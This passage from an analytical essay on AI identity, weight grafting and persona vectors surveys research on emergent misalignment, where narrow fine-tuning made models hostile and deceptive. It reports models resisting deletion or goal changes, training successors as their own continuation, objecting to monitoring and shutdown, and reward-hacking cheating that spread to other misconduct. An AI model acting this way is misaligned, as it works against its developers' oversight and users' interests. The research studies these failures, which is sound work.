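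such links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what they carry resembles an intention. When the model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and shaped the words that led up to it. Beckmann and Butlin use this against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. The main difficulty for the virtual instance is that its character may change completely during a long conversation, so it doesn't always have one coherent set of values either.

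Chalmers favours the thread. Some services switch between models partway through a conversation, and the thread is the whole sequence, linked because each model takes over from the one before. This fits the experience of users, who feel they are talking to one partner throughout. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't use the old one's stored numbers and has to process the transcript again with its own weights, so the earlier intentions may be lost. If the switch came after "His hunger", for instance, the new model might never reach the word "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

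Their own two proposals rely on the idea of a persona. On the instance-persona view, the individual is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If a character with different values replaces the helpful assistant, one mind ends and another begins. This view is attractive because each individual then has fairly coherent beliefs and desires, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

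Beckmann and Butlin test this view against the case of Phineas Gage, a responsible and well-liked railway worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet the standard view is that he remained the same person. Defenders of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage had one continuous body, which may matter for human beings but has no clear counterpart in a language model. Memory is a more serious problem for them. Gage remembered his life before the accident, and a new persona likewise has access to everything the old one stored earlier in the conversation, so the view implies that a mind can begin already connected to somebody else's thoughts.

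A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives some idea of what those connections do. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the transcript, they edited the model's stored numbers for its own earlier replies, moving them towards the usual assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. A character seems to persist in a conversation partly because the model keeps drawing on traces of that character stored from its earlier replies.

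The model-persona view places the individual in the model again, but identifies it with only the mechanisms that produce one persona. All conversations in which that persona appears are then activities of a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who grows attached to such a character, loses the account, and gets the same model to produce the same character in a new conversation. The view explains why it is natural to think that the user has recovered something. Its main weakness is that no memory or intention links the conversations. The persona might come to believe a report in one conversation and disbelieve it in another, without either conversation affecting the other. The view also requires personas to have definite boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

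### The same graft under each view

The views disagree about what Huang and colleagues did when they added the chat vector.

| View | The individual | Effect of the chat vector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of weights | Replaces one individual with a similar one that has a different manner |
| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation | Changes nobody, but affects everyone who comes into existence later |
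| Thread | One conversation, whichever models run it | Changes nobody, unless researchers add it during the conversation |
| Instance-persona | One persona within one conversation | Changes nobody, but gives later conversations an assistant |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona in one model | Creates an assistant in new weights, or strengthens one that was there |

If a particular set of weights defines the individual, as in the first row, then different weights mean a different individual. This may look too strict, since people commonly say that a model has changed when its weights have. But to say that the same model gained a manner, we have to let the weights vary somewhat and decide how much.

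On the three views that tie the individual to a conversation, nobody corresponds to the patient in the transplant comparison, because the researchers add the vector while no conversation is running. Each later individual has the new manner from the start. Adding the vector is therefore more like altering an embryo, before there is anyone to ask, than like operating on an adult.

Adding the vector during a conversation would make the comparison fit better. The service would then reprocess the transcript with the changed weights. Beckmann and Butlin discuss two similar cases. If a conversation moves to another machine with the same weights, reprocessing restores almost exactly the same internal states. If it moves to a different model, the states are new. A graft lies between these cases, and the coefficient b determines how close it is to each. An intention such as ending on "rabbit" would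 probably survive a graft with a very small b but might not survive one with b = 1. Researchers could measure this survival directly, and it would be a matter of degree, as connectedness is for Parfit.

### A character on another network

Of these views, only the thread view lets one individual span two networks, and only within a single conversation. The model-persona view defines a mind by the mechanisms in a given model, so it treats the donor's assistant and the recipient's as two minds with similar characters. Jan Kulveit's essay "The Pando Problem" (2025) is more permissive and claims that a character can be reinstated on a different network. The title refers to an aspen grove in Utah whose trunks look like separate trees but share one root system and are a single organism.

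The claim could mean that the recipient has the same kind of character as the donor or, more strongly, that it has that very character. The chat vector supports the weaker reading well. Vectors from two other assistants built on Llama 2 also turned the Chinese model into a competent assistant, with the resulting models scoring 6.85 and 7.28, and Llama 2's own vector worked in a Korean model. The stronger reading would be supported if the recipient resembled its own donor more than it resembled other assistants. The English refusals and the mathematics scores are some evidence of that, but they concern a habit and an ability, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured traits such as temperament or values in detail.

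"The Artificial Self" (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, describes six things a model could take itself to be, according to Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026): an instance, its weights, a persona, a lineage, a collective, or a system that includes its surrounding tools. It argues that changing which of these a model identifies with can alter its behaviour as much as changing its goals. It also shows that a fine-tuned persona can direct its own replication into fresh weights, so researchers need not be the only ones who move a character. This does not settle whether the replica is the same individual or a copy.

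### Asking the recipient whether it survived

Hao and Ho's experiments show why the grafted model's own answer would be poor evidence on this matter. They trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, on statements about what "I" refers to. In separate runs, each model learned that it was its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each run used 1,200 short dialogues that specified what would count as the same self and when that self would end. The dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements, and another model checked each one for these.

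Hao and Ho then proposed changes to the models, such as deleting all copies of the weights or replacing the goal, and recorded how often the models rejected them. They report that training raised rejection of the change that would end the model's own supposed self by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preferences. They describe these as gains over the original models. The rates they list for each model don't average out that way:

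| What the model learned that it was | Original models reject (%) | Models with this training reject (%) | Models with the other four trainings reject (%) | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 24 | 45 |
| Instance | 29 | 62 | 7 | 52 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | 58 | 27 |
| Goal | 69 | 69 | 62 | 8 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 | 24 |

The original models already rejected 97 per cent of proposals to change their preferences, so a gain of 24 points over them is impossible. The reported figures are much closer to the differences between each model and the models that had learned a different answer. The average changes from the original models are about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. Even these averages are unreliable, because the original gpt-oss-120b usually declined to answer.

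The comparison between trained models still shows that what a model has learned to call "I" affects which changes it resists. The effect is large for weights and instance and small for goals. It isn't always selective. Models that identified with their running instance rejected a change of goal 85 per cent of the time, more often than models that identified with the goal did. The dialogues never suggested that ending was bad, so the resistance presumably came from the models' earlier training. The new training only redirected it, which makes this partly a case of evocation.

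Hao and Ho also told the models about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. The original models almost never said yes. Models that identified with their preferences said yes 83 per cent of the time, and those that identified with their instance never did. Another scenario let the model decide how to train its successor. The original models nearly always chose to make it an independent model that followed the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario they print leaves the choice to the model. All these results are choices that models made in imagined situations and did not act on, and each version was trained only once.

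Suppose that each version of Huang and colleagues' Chinese model had to judge what the chat vector did to it. By the definitions that Hao and Ho taught:

- A model that is its weights would say that the grafted model is someone else, and that the original survives as long as somebody keeps the old file.
- A model that is its running instance would say that any new conversation is someone else, with or without a graft.
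- A model that is its family would say that nothing happened to it, and that the donor, another Llama 2 model, had been the same self all along.
- A model that is its goal would say that it survived if its objective stayed the same.
- A model that is its preferences would say that it ended if the graft changed them, and that the donor is now present in the recipient if the donor's preferences came across intact.

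These answers come from different training but concern the same weights. A sincere-sounding "yes, I am still here" would therefore show which definition the model had learned, and perhaps which changes it would resist next.

Grafting an assistant's whole post-training raises a further problem, because a model usually learns how to talk about itself during post-training. If the grafted model is asked whether the recipient survived, its answer may have come from the donor. To check, researchers could ask the donor, the recipient before the graft, and the grafted model at several values of b the same questions about identity. If the answers moved towards the donor's as b increased, the grafted model would be giving the donor's view of whether the recipient had survived.

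## Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

Grafting one skill or trait makes sense only if training the donor on it mainly changes that skill or trait. Betley and colleagues found an exception in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Such a model may praise dictators and recommend crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Training on secure code had no such effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves against the intentions of its developers or the interests of its users.

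Accounts differ on how often it happened. Nadaf gives Betley and colleagues' rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Beckmann and Butlin give 50 per cent of evaluation questions, but they may be counting questions rather than answers.

Narrow training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, but correct answers in the same subjects did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model began with freelance work and selling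 valuables. After training on bad car advice, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Anthropic saw a similar spread from data that looks more innocent. Models trained on mistaken answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. A dataset's topic is a poor guide to the traits it will change, but Anthropic could often predict which traits a dataset would strengthen by measuring how far its examples activated each persona vector. In real conversations, for example, some requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, although nothing about them looked like flattery.

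### The characters behind the bad advice

Wang and colleagues looked for what the bad datasets had in common using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 directions whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. The direction that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to prompts meant to get round a model's rules by having it play someone else. Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

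The misaligned models didn't all acquire the same character, though. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas adding a sarcasm direction did make it less accurate. No single direction produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model. Narrow training seems to shift a group of associated traits, and the group varies with the data.

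In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models, including features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Fine-tuning strengthened these and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that models learn such characters in pre-training.

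Training on different narrow datasets also changes models internally in similar ways. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2025) showing that the misalignment is concentrated in a direction, and that separately trained models converge on it. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found that they shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with the 0.11 expected by chance.

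Nadaf also looked for such directions before any harmful training. He ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, attributing it once to a dangerously reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Because the answer was the same, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. The sets of directions found this way for four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where chance would give less than 0.001. When the directions were added to the model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

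This is good evidence of evocation, since the unmodified model could already produce the behaviour. It doesn't show when the model acquired the directions, because Nadaf extracted them from a finished assistant.

### Why training finds the general solution

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why narrow training affects a model's answers on other topics. In the first, bad answers are evidence about who wrote them, so training on them changes the model's representation of the author, which affects its answers on every topic. In the second, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of that happens to affect other topics.

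Betley and colleagues' security-course experiment favours the first explanation, because the code stayed the same and only its apparent purpose changed. Nadaf's results are less clear. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of what the two steps had in common. A step on ordinary, harmless chat moved the model more directly towards misaligned answers than either. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the reverse of the original pattern.

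There may also be a simpler reason. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that training reduces its error faster by adjusting a general persona direction than by learning the narrow behaviour. A model with two adjustable weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the examples require a push of 6 towards bad advice on medical questions. Changing the first weight by 1 adds 3 to the push on every topic, while changing the second by 1 adds 1 on medical questions only. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so it changes them in the ratio 3 to 1 and stops at 1.8 and 0.6:

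3 · 1.8 + 1 · 0.6 = 6

On an unrelated question, only the first weight acts, but the push is still 5.4. Changing the second weight alone by 6 would have fitted the examples just as well without affecting other topics, but that solution is more than three times as far from the starting point.

Experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that a model needs little information to find the general solution. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for wrong answers in a narrow subject. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes included references to having a "bad boy" persona.

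### Historical roles and changed beliefs

A model can also take on a character without changing this much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. They then tested it on claims each character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an ether.

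They mainly used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns from a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, they tested a version of the same model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

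| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defends the claim when challenged (%) | Reasons from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The models in the first row identified themselves as the character 98.4 per cent of the time, but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. Open Character Training goes further by training the model to follow a written account of the character's outlook and then to describe itself as that character. The misaligned model had the largest rise in truth score, although it had not been trained on the claims being scored, which denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

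The rows use different claims, so the comparison is inexact. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than to belief. But more training doesn't explain the difference, because characters trained on as many examples as the misaligned models still showed smaller changes.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. They point out that the direction separating true from false rotated in the misaligned model, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original. Open Character Training rotated it further, to 0.40, but raised the truth scores less, so rotation does not reliably measure how deeply a model has adopted a character.

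The persona-feature explanation would be that the same model switched to a different character that was already available. Beckmann and Butlin mention work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a truth direction followed the views of whichever persona was active. If that holds generally, the higher scores could reflect the new persona's opinions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also weakens the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Evocation would then be an incomplete description, because training would damage that ability as well as select a character.

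### A model that claims to be conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make a single claim about itself, that it was conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model also came to dislike having its reasoning monitored, to express sadness about being shut down, and to want lasting memory, more autonomy and moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The model remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. Two open models changed in the same ways, but less strongly.

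Two of Chua and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the preferences were already available before fine-tuning. When they told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions, and much more strongly than after fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, had a similar pattern of preferences without any such fine-tuning.

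A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* argued that the model's preferences come from combining a new view of itself with moral reasoning it already had. One could test this by asking the original GPT-4.1 how people should treat another AI that is definitely conscious. If it recommends lasting memory and moral consideration for that AI, a model that believes it is conscious would only need to apply the same principles to itself.

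This would be a different kind of connection from the one between flawed maths and cruelty. Someone who comes to believe that a being is conscious may well infer that its interests matter, because consciousness is a reason to think so. A wrong answer in arithmetic is no reason to flatter people, so those two behaviours are more likely to be connected through the sort of character who would do both.

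### What a misaligned donor passes on

A task vector labelled "car maintenance" could also contain a general disposition to cause harm. A recipient model that has already been fine-tuned may or may not take on that disposition.

Zhou and Rodolà tested this by merging adapters. They took one that had made a model misaligned and mixed it with another trained on the same base:

new weights = base + (1 − λ) · misaligned adapter + λ · partner

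The partner was either a harmless adapter, resized to match the strength of the first adapter, or a second misaligned adapter trained on a different subject. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained. For two misaligned adapters, 100% is the average of their separate misalignment rates, weighted by their shares.

| Partner's share (λ) | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner |
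|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 89 | 77 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 91 | 45 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 83 | 19 | 88 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 96 | 5 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 92 |

Averaging the donor's adapter with a harmless one passed on almost none of the donor's broad misalignment. Averaging two misaligned adapters trained on different subjects, medicine and finance, preserved nearly all of it. The two-weight model behaves the same way if we assume that misaligned answers appear only when the push exceeds 4. On unrelated questions, averaging two misaligned adapters leaves the full push of 5.4, because both contain it, while averaging one of them with a harmless adapter leaves 2.7.

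The broad misalignment also faded sooner than the narrow behaviour. When the harmless partner had a 40 per cent share in the Qwen merge, 10 per cent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 per cent of the bad medical advice. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 such comparisons and significantly worse in none. Someone who tested a merged model only for general hostility might therefore miss that it still gave dangerous medical advice.

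Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60 per cent of an adapter's changes and deleted the rest, 20 to 30 per cent of the narrow behaviour remained, but never more than about 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. But the broad misalignment could also disappear first without redundancy. If we reduce both pushes in the two-weight model to seven tenths of their size, they become 4.2 on medical questions and about 3.8 on others, so only the medical push still exceeds 4, the level at which the behaviour shows. The narrow behaviour would last longer because it started further above that level.

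In all these mergers, a larger share for one adapter means a smaller share for the other. Zhou and Rodolà didn't try the usual graft, which adds all of the donor's fine-tuning to all of the recipient's. That graft would not dilute the donor's fine-tuning, so the broad misalignment could well survive unless the recipient's own training opposed it. Such opposition can be strong. When the researchers left an adapter for retrieving information at its natural size, it removed both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour with a share of only 10 per cent.

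Research on merging whole models is less reassuring. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites a study by Hammoud and colleagues (2024) in which one misaligned model could largely determine how safe the merged model was, while ordinary test scores hardly changed. That study concerned unsafe models in general, not emergent misalignment.

Training on two tasks together can also produce abilities that adding the separate task vectors can't reproduce. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. One adapter had learned to classify activations, another to answer questions about the instructions behind them, and a third to do both. In 23.7 per cent of cases, the third could discover a secret word that the other model was hiding, although nobody had trained it to do so. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5 per cent, and the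 best merger of the two reached 12.6, so much of the ability came from learning the tasks together. The best weighted sum of the two adapters could reconstruct only 37 per cent of the squared length of the jointly trained one.

### How far the change goes and whether it lasts

Emergent misalignment rarely affects all of a model's behaviour. The three misaligned models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested gave misaligned answers to between 6 and 12.6 per cent of open-ended questions. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, three quarters of the data had to be bad. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually spread most strongly to tasks like the one in training, and that changing the task reduced it more than changing the topic. A model trained to give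 bad medical advice might therefore be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful story.

The change is also often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the general misalignment can fade while some of the tendency to write insecure code remains.

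*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model became misaligned under more realistic conditions. After standard alignment training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own.

Developers can sometimes also prevent the change, for example with preventive steering. When Nadaf deleted the shared persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. But deleting the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, rather than blocking only the side effects.

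MacDiarmid and colleagues used a more selective method. Their model had learned to cheat by exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. They gave it documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general, and the broader misalignment disappeared. In that model, at least, cheating had led to other misconduct because of what the model had learned about the sort of character who cheats.

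## Whether a character can be put together from separate traits

Training can link traits that seem unrelated. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile. Training can also separate traits, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did when they broke the link between cheating and general misconduct. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how far a person can have one trait without others. Holists about character think that a trait is what it is only through its relations to the rest of the character. On that view, nobody could simply add kindness to a character, because kindness among different traits would be a different thing. Their opponents think of a character as a collection of separate traits, and some of them think those traits are very narrow.

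### Arguments for the whole

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether the parts of virtue, such as courage and justice, are like the parts of a face, which do different jobs, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras chooses the face and points out that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates replies that people trained to dive into wells are confident because they know what they are doing, and that anyone equally confident without that knowledge is mad rather than brave. If courage is knowledge of what to fear, and the other virtues are also knowledge of good and bad, nobody can have one without the rest.

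Aristotle defends a more cautious version in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.13). He allows that people are born with tendencies to be brave or generous, and that they can have one without the other. But he compares a tendency without judgement to a strong body without sight, which falls hard when it moves. He thinks full courage needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation, and that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues.

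In "The Limited Unity of Virtue" (1996), Neera Badhwar questions that last step. Wisdom may extend to one part of life and not another. A woman may understand friendship well enough to be kind, honest and fair with her friends, yet lack that kind of understanding at work. Her virtues within friendship need each other, since kindness without honesty easily becomes flattery, but she can have them there without having the same virtues at work.

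These arguments apply only to virtues, because cruelty and extraversion don't require wisdom. Donald Davidson's holism covers the mind in general. "Mental Events" (1970) argues that we can't assign beliefs to people one at a time, because each makes sense only alongside other beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson later discussed a dog that barks up an oak because it supposedly believes a cat is there. To believe something about a tree, the dog would need other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow or have leaves. It wouldn't need any particular one of these, but if it had none, we would have no reason to say its belief was about a tree. Traits seem to depend on other mental states in the same way, since giving money away is generous if the giver wants to help but bribery if she wants a favour.

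In "Brain Writing and Mind Reading" (1975), Daniel Dennett imagines a surgeon who rewires Tom's brain to give him the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any brothers, Tom mentions the one in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother and wonder why he said he did, in which case the belief disappears as soon as he examines it. Or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland, in which case he is too confused to count as believing it. Dennett concludes that the surgeon has failed either way, because a belief can't be installed without the others that support it.

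### Arguments for the parts

Gilbert Harman (1999) and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argue from experiments that people have far less character than we suppose. Doris emphasizes a 1972 study in which a woman dropped her papers in front of people leaving a telephone booth. Of the 16 who had just found a coin in the booth, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. Later attempts to repeat the study had mixed results. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found an average correlation of only about 0.23 between honesty in one kind of situation and honesty in another. Harman takes such results to suggest that there may be no ordinary character traits. Doris accepts narrow ones, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, and thinks that one person's narrow traits needn't fit together.

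Trait psychologists reply that a single act is a poor measure of anything. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, the correlation between averages over two sets of n situations is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For r = 0.23 and n = 20, this gives about 0.86. So a child's honesty in one test predicts little about their honesty in the next, but the average over twenty tests predicts the average over another twenty very well. Trait psychologists therefore disagree with Doris about how broad traits are. They also disagree with the holists, because they treat the Big Five as largely separate dimensions. How outgoing people are, for example, predicts little about how organised they are.

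### Can a network hold a separate item?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some neural networks have no separable beliefs. They began with how we ordinarily explain actions. Suppose Alice had two reasons for going to her office, to send email and to see her research assistant. We assume there is a fact about which reason moved her on this occasion. That requires beliefs to be distinct items, so that one can cause an action while another plays no part, and people can gain or lose them individually.

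Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, including "Dogs have fur", and another to classify the same sixteen plus "Fish have eggs". No weight or group of weights in the second network stored the additional fact. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and each weight contributed to many answers. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

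Task vectors weaken one step of the argument. If researchers had trained the second network from the finished weights of the first, the difference between the two sets of weights would be a task vector for "Fish have eggs". This vector would be spread over the whole network, but they could still add or remove it as a single item. A fact can therefore have a removable cause even if it has no specific location in the network. Researchers might also be able to test the question about Alice by subtracting one vector and seeing whether she still goes to the office.

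The test works only if the subtraction leaves her other beliefs unchanged, and in a network this small it probably wouldn't. Ramsey and colleagues can also point out that a trait is much coarser than a belief. Researchers might be able to remove a model's hostility as a unit even if they could never remove its belief about fish.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether separate beliefs might instead be found in the activations. They objected that activations come and go, while a person keeps thousands of beliefs at once. The objection only partly applies to a persona vector, because the weights keep a lasting tendency to produce activity in the vector's direction.

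### Place, control and independence

Calling a trait "modular" can mean that it has its own location in the weights, that researchers have a separate way to strengthen or weaken it, or that changing it doesn't affect the other traits.

These can differ even in a network with two weights. Suppose both weights equal 1, and the inputs are (1, 1) for a question about cats and (1, −1) for a question about fish. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 2 for cats and 0 for fish.

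| Change to the weights | New weights | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Add (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Add (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Adding (0.5, −0.5) changes every weight but affects only the fish answer, while adding (1, 0) changes a single weight and affects both answers. So a change spread over the whole network can avoid side effects that a change to one weight causes.

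Evidence that each trait has its own location in a model is mixed. Panigrahi and colleagues located skills in very few weights, but Sun and colleagues' personality vectors overlapped. A disposition may have no unique location even in the activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found several orthogonal directions that all tracked a model's preferences.

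The evidence for control is much better. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits included a therapist's empathy, sarcasm and resourcefulness. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 before and after steering. A trait counted as *natural* if it started at 70 or more and steering added little, *steerable* if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points, and *intractable* if it started low and stayed there or if the method failed.

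In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable. The latter model refused to write the examples needed for a vector for evil. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b worked in the original, although some refusals remained in the original's written reasoning. This graft between siblings is another case of a recipient displaying a trait it had refused to demonstrate.

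Zeng and colleagues only pushed traits upwards, so their test doesn't show whether natural traits can be controlled too. *PERSONA* (2026) gives some evidence that they may be, since its vectors reliably strengthened their traits when added and weakened them when subtracted. But according to *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the effect of Big Five vectors depends heavily on context, and an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrides them.

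### Why independence is doubtful

Many steering experiments measure only the trait the researchers meant to change. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that adjusting one Big Five trait probably affects the others, but leaves measuring those effects to later work. Hunter and colleagues did measure them and found that other traits also changed, though less than the targeted one.

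*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for some traits, such as agreeableness and openness, were correlated. Forcing all the directions to be at right angles to one another removed the overlap but made steering much less effective. Part of what makes a model more agreeable therefore seems to be shared with other traits. A holist would expect this, but the shared part may just be something every fluent answer needs, as the paper proposes.

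*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference as the main obstacle to steering several traits at once. To reduce it, the paper computes each new vector from activations that already include the effects of the earlier ones. This works better than adding vectors computed separately, but the right vector for a trait then depends on which others are already in place, so traits can no longer be treated as ready-made parts.

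*PERSONA* disagrees, citing experiments that steer several traits at once to claim that its traits are causally independent. Its vectors for opposite traits point in strongly opposed directions, which is consistent with the claim because a model that becomes crueller should also become less kind. Traits with no obvious connection in meaning are a harder test of the claim.

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both traits' vectors at full strength. They counted a pair as collapsed if each trait scored more than 20 points lower than it did alone. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, but no pair that included a natural trait did. Only 3 of the 19 traits were natural in this model, so that finding rests on 51 pairs that all involve the same three traits. Two vectors at full strength also disturb the activations more than one does, so some pairs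 may have collapsed because the disturbance was too large, regardless of how the traits relate.

It isn't always clear what counts as a side effect. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering a model towards low openness could make it refuse to interact. This can be described as damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, or as what a closed-off character would do. If the refusal is part of the trait, removing it would leave a weaker or different trait, as holists have argued.

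### The space of personas

Controls for individual traits might combine into a much smaller set of controls for whole characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a set in three models. For each of 275 roles, including *reviewer*, *pirate*, *ghost* and *hive*, they wrote five prompts telling the model to play the role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't show the role and separated full performances from partial ones, in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for full and partial performances.

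This gave between 377 and 463 points per model, since some roles supplied two points and others were dropped. Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the number of components that the same number of points would need if they varied equally in every direction they could span.

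| Model | Points | Components for 70% of the variance | With equal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 313 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 |

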